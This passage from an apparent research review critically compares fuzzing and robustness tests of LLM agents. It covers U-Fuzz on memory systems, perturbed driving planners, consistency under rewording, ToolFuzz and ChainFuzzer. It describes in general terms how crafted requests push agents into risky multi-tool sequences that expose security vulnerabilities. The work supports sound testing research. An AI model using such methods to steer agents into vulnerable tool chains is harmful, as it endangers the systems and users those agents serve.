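| LongMemEval-S, A-Mem | 48.0 | 45.3 | 66.3 | 33.3 |
| LongMemEval-S, Graphiti | 36.7 | 42.7 | 53.0 | 30.7 |
| LongMemEval-S, MemOS | 35.7 | 26.0 | 42.7 | 29.0 |

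Changing both found 20% to 38% more failures than the better of the two narrow versions. Three campaigns per version are too few for any single row to reach significance on the usual rank test. But changing both found more failures in all eight rows, and each gap is at least three times the standard deviation between campaigns.

Question changes beat memory changes in six rows. Memory changes did better in both rows for Graphiti, which stores facts as a graph. The team suggests that updates and deletions in the graph alter the paths that later searches follow. A tester who had tried only Graphiti, or only the other three systems, would have wrongly generalized about which kind of change finds more.

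Which type of change finds more failures also depends on the number of runs. Question changes found failures faster at first and then levelled off, while memory changes started slowly and kept finding new ones. At τ-bench's 61 cents a run, 8,000 runs would cost about $4,900. Someone testing the airline assistant with only a few hundred runs might stop while question changes are still ahead.

The team attributes the slow start to the work of building and checking each new memory state. But the budget counts only valid runs, so building a memory state should use none of it. Memory changes may instead expose failures less often at first.

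### What the U-Fuzz figures leave open

The largest gap in the study is that the team counts "unique" failures without saying when two failures count as one. Each operator has its own definition of failure, so a reworded question and a memory update that both bring up the same outdated record might count as two, which would favour the version with more operators. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call tools, suggests a fairer rule because it locates the earliest stage at which a call went wrong, such as choosing the wrong tool or misreading its output. That stage need not match what the tester changed.

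The team also describes the failures from question and memory changes as complementary, but gives no figures for how much they overlap. If they never overlap, the two narrow campaigns on LoCoMo with Mem0 found a total of 60.0 failures in 16,000 runs. The combined campaign found 45.3, or 76% as many, in half the runs. Across all eight rows, this share ranges from 67% to 78%. This is roughly what one would expect if the combined campaign split its runs between question and memory changes and each half found its own failures, with diminishing returns.

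If the overlap were large, say 20 shared failures, the two narrow campaigns would have found only 40 different failures between them, so the combined campaign must have found some that neither of them did. This is possible because U-Fuzz can reuse a variant as a seed, and so change the memory behind a question it has already changed. A list of which campaign found which failure would show whether this happened.

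Xu and colleagues found that changes to the same part of the context overlapped more in which tasks they hurt than changes of the same type did. Each of the twelve combinations of part and type still affected a distinct set of tasks, but some of the differences are probably due to chance because each version was run only once.

The budget also excludes set-up costs, including those of discarded variants and of replaying whole conversations, which U-Fuzz has to do when a memory system can't copy a saved state. Counting these costs would hurt the memory and combined versions most. It might not reverse the main result, because question changes had begun to level off and would gain little from the money saved. Replaying a conversation could also produce a slightly different memory, and the study reports no reruns of unchanged cases to measure how many failures arise that way.

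Some of the counted failures might not affect the answer a user gets, because after an update U-Fuzz reports a failure if the old record ranks above the new one, even if the agent reads both and answers correctly. In an experiment using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a version that checks only final answers found more failures than random mutation, but that experiment did not separate question changes from memory changes.

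The baselines used the same seeds and budget as U-Fuzz, but the team does not say whether the baselines used all six operators. If the coverage-guided baseline did, then the question-only version of U-Fuzz found more failures in every row because it searched a narrower space more effectively. If that baseline had fewer operators, its low totals partly reflect a narrower space.

Retrieving more of the stored entries did not by itself expose more failures. On LoCoMo with Mem0, the baseline retrieved 59% of the entries at least once and the combined version of U-Fuzz retrieved 62%, but U-Fuzz found 64% more failures. With Graphiti, the baseline retrieved slightly more entries than U-Fuzz (47% against 46%) but found fewer than half as many failures.

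### Phrasing and sensor readings in one search

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, put both kinds of change into a single search. Their models drive a simulated car by reading a text description of nearby vehicles and choosing one of five actions, such as merging left or slowing down. The team froze the simulation at selected moments and varied what the model read:

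- **Instructions and presentation:** a cautious or aggressive driving style, worked examples or none, and details in fixed or random order. These give 8 combinations.
- **Sensor readings:** any selection of position, speed, acceleration and lane (at least one), with or without noise. These give 30 combinations.

Together they make 240 settings (8 × 30). A tree search, broadly similar to GPTFuzzer's, looked for settings that made the model uncertain. The model answered five times in each setting the search visited, and the team treated three or more different actions as a sign of uncertainty. One version of the search could explore all 240 settings, while two versions that required less computation covered only about 60.

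By one of the team's measures, 45% of the settings visited in the full search made the model uncertain, compared with 45% and 43% in the two partial searches. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search is efficient, but a random quarter of the settings would, on average, contain the same share of uncertain ones as the whole. A search that steered towards uncertainty should have found a higher share, and for Qwen, the most capable of the three models, the share fell from 24% to 20%. The study had no random baseline, so its results give little reason to credit the tree search.

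The results for individual settings are more informative about width. In one scenario with a Llama model, the team scored the variety of the five answers from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). Removing the lane information raised the score from 0 to 0.94 under one combination of other changes and lowered it from 0.87 to 0 under another. These are the most extreme of many cases, each with only five answers, so the true effects are probably smaller. They still suggest that testing one kind of change at a time could miss a large effect.

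Prompt changes also did well here. In a separate test, shuffling the order of the details had what the team calls a drastic effect on how often the models changed their decision, whether or not the readings were noisy. Shuffling changes only the presentation and is very easy to do.

The published results combine the two kinds of change, but the team could use the full search to compare the 8 settings that change only the instructions and presentation with the 30 that change only the sensor readings. This could show directly which kind matters more, and the team has already stored most of the answers it needs. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of failure, because a driver who can't see how fast the other cars are going may have good reason to hesitate.

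### Steady under rewording, brittle under structural change

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) report a sharper contrast in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They tested two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5-mini and the open-source OpenHands with Kimi-K2, on software repair, data transformation and function calling. Some changes affected the wording, through paraphrase, translation into another language and back, or added noise. Others affected the structure of the task, for example by reordering database columns, adding decoy functions or requiring a different output format.

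They measured consistency as the share of pairs of runs that agree on pass or fail. If the original and two of its three variants pass and the third variant fails, three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 0.5. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Consistency stayed between 0.75 and 0.90 under changes of wording. Two structural changes hurt OpenHands much more:

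| Change | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report moved to a tool server, where the agent has to look it up | 0.253 | 0.605 |
| Answer required in XML instead of JSON | 0.001 | 0.345 |

A drop to 0.001 is far too large to be random variation. However, the contrast is better described as one between wording and structure than as one between the request and the rest of the context, because both changes altered the prompt. The first change also replaced the prompt's description of the bug with an instruction to look it up. The XML requirement is itself an instruction in the prompt, so a prompt fuzzer with an operator for output formats could have found that failure.

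Raj and colleagues attribute the XML failures to malformed XML, such as mismatched tags, but at least some may come from misusing a tool. In their published example, the agent calls a file editor without a required argument more than 15 times, until the run times out after 300 seconds. When using JSON, the agent wrote the file with a simple shell command.

The accuracy of 0.253 has a standard error of 0.165, but independent results on 500 tasks would give about 0.02, so something must have differed between whole trials, perhaps the fake tool server. The consistency of 0.345 also needs explaining. If nearly all the XML runs failed, the published formula could not give a value below 0.4, because the failed runs agree with each other. A value of 0.345 would make sense if the team compared the changed runs only with the originals, but it would then mainly reflect the agent's failure on about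 a third of the original tasks.

Other results in the paper go against the contrast. On 50 repair tasks, paraphrasing a request three, six and then ten times in a row gradually lowered accuracy. Adding unused code to the project, which is a change to the environment, had little effect, and accuracy was slightly higher with a medium amount than with a small one. Rewording may have lowered accuracy partly because it changed some of the tasks. In one published example, a request for the colour values of maroon became a request for those of burgundy, which are different.

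### Tool faults that user prompts can find

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for prompt-level testing, using generated user requests to find faults in tools and their documentation. It first fuzzes the tool itself to find inputs that break it, then has a language model write ordinary requests that would lead an agent to use such inputs.

ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers that cause no error by writing groups of requests with the same meaning, for example by replacing "San Francisco" with "SF". It flags a group only if the tool's inputs and outputs both vary across the group and a language model judges that the agent's answers differ from the majority answer of a separate model.

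One of the faults was in a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When asked for cancer research from 2020, the agent put "2020" among the search words and got a paper from 2024. The tool's documentation did not explain how to search by date. After Milev and colleagues added this, the agent wrote a correct query. On new tasks with a terminal tool, an agent's success rate rose from 21.5% to 30.4% after a model revised the documentation using ToolFuzz's examples, and to 25.4% when the model revised it without them.

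This fault was already in the tool, so the right request could expose it. A simulated PubMed that always returned the right papers would have hidden it.

The size of ToolFuzz's advantage over two simpler methods depends on what one counts. In those methods, GPT-4o writes test requests from the tool's documentation, with or without the source code.

| Method | Requests tested for errors | Requests that caused an error | Distinct errors | Requests tested for wrong answers | Confirmed wrong answers |
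|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 | 2,521 | 622 |
| GPT-4o with documentation | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 | 7,308 | 11 |
| GPT-4o with documentation and code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 | 9,701 | 15 |

ToolFuzz confirmed over 40 times as many wrong answers as the better of the other two methods, but this counts requests, many of which may have failed because of the same gap in the documentation. Where Milev and colleagues counted distinct errors, all three methods found nearly the same number. ToolFuzz used far fewer requests to find them, but without discovery curves we can't tell how many errors the other two methods had found after their first 3,297 requests. Of the 1,156 requests that ToolFuzz flagged for wrong answers, 46% were false alarms.

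The three methods also found different faults. If each pair of a tool and an error type is counted once, ToolFuzz found 37, the better of the other two found 35, and all three together found about 60. The combined total used all three budgets, so comparing it with a single method's total is not fair. But it suggests that variety can help within prompt-level testing too, and that some of U-Fuzz's gain may come from having more operators of any kind.

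Reports from users also support testing changes in wording. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) ties each of its 22 kinds of change to problems reported on GitHub or in published studies. In one case, a typo led an agent to invent a tool name, and in another, a paraphrase sent a query to the wrong tool.

### Faults that need several tools

ToolFuzz tests tools one at a time, while *ChainFuzzer* looks for security vulnerabilities that span several. It analyses the tools' code to find risky sequences, then revises a request until the agent reliably follows the chosen sequence. These revisions raised the share of sequences the agent could complete from 27% to 95%.

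ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities across 20 open-source agents with 998 tools, and 302 of those vulnerabilities need more than one tool to trigger. A test that triggers one tool at a time would miss those 302 by definition. The campaign used about 121 million tokens, but this count doesn't show how many vulnerabilities a single-tool fuzzer would have found with the same number of tokens. ChainFuzzer also reaches many of these tool sequences through the user's request, so its advantage over single-tool tests is not evidence against changing prompts. Its tests are wider because they target combinations of tools.

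### Which studies used equal budgets

Among these studies, only the U-Fuzz experiment gives narrow and wide versions of the same search an equal number of runs and counts distinct failures. Several others try each kind of change the same number of times, which allows a fair comparison of failure rates but does not show how many different failures a campaign would find.

| Study | What it compares | Equal budget? |
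|---|---|---|
| *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* | Changes to the question, the memory, or both | Yes in valid runs, but not in set-up costs |
| Xu and colleagues | Average scores after changes to four parts of the context | One attempt per version, with no search for distinct failures |
| *AgentNoiseBench* | Average success under request noise and tool noise | Four attempts per task, with no search for distinct failures |
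| Raj and colleagues | Accuracy and consistency under each change | Three trials per prompt, with no search for distinct failures |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Full and partial searches of one mixed space | No: up to 240 settings against about 60, and no search of phrasing alone |
| Milev and colleagues | Three ways of writing requests | No: the rivals tested about three to nine times as many requests |
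| *ChainFuzzer* | Its own findings, sorted by whether they need several tools | No: the count of 302 involves no rival method |
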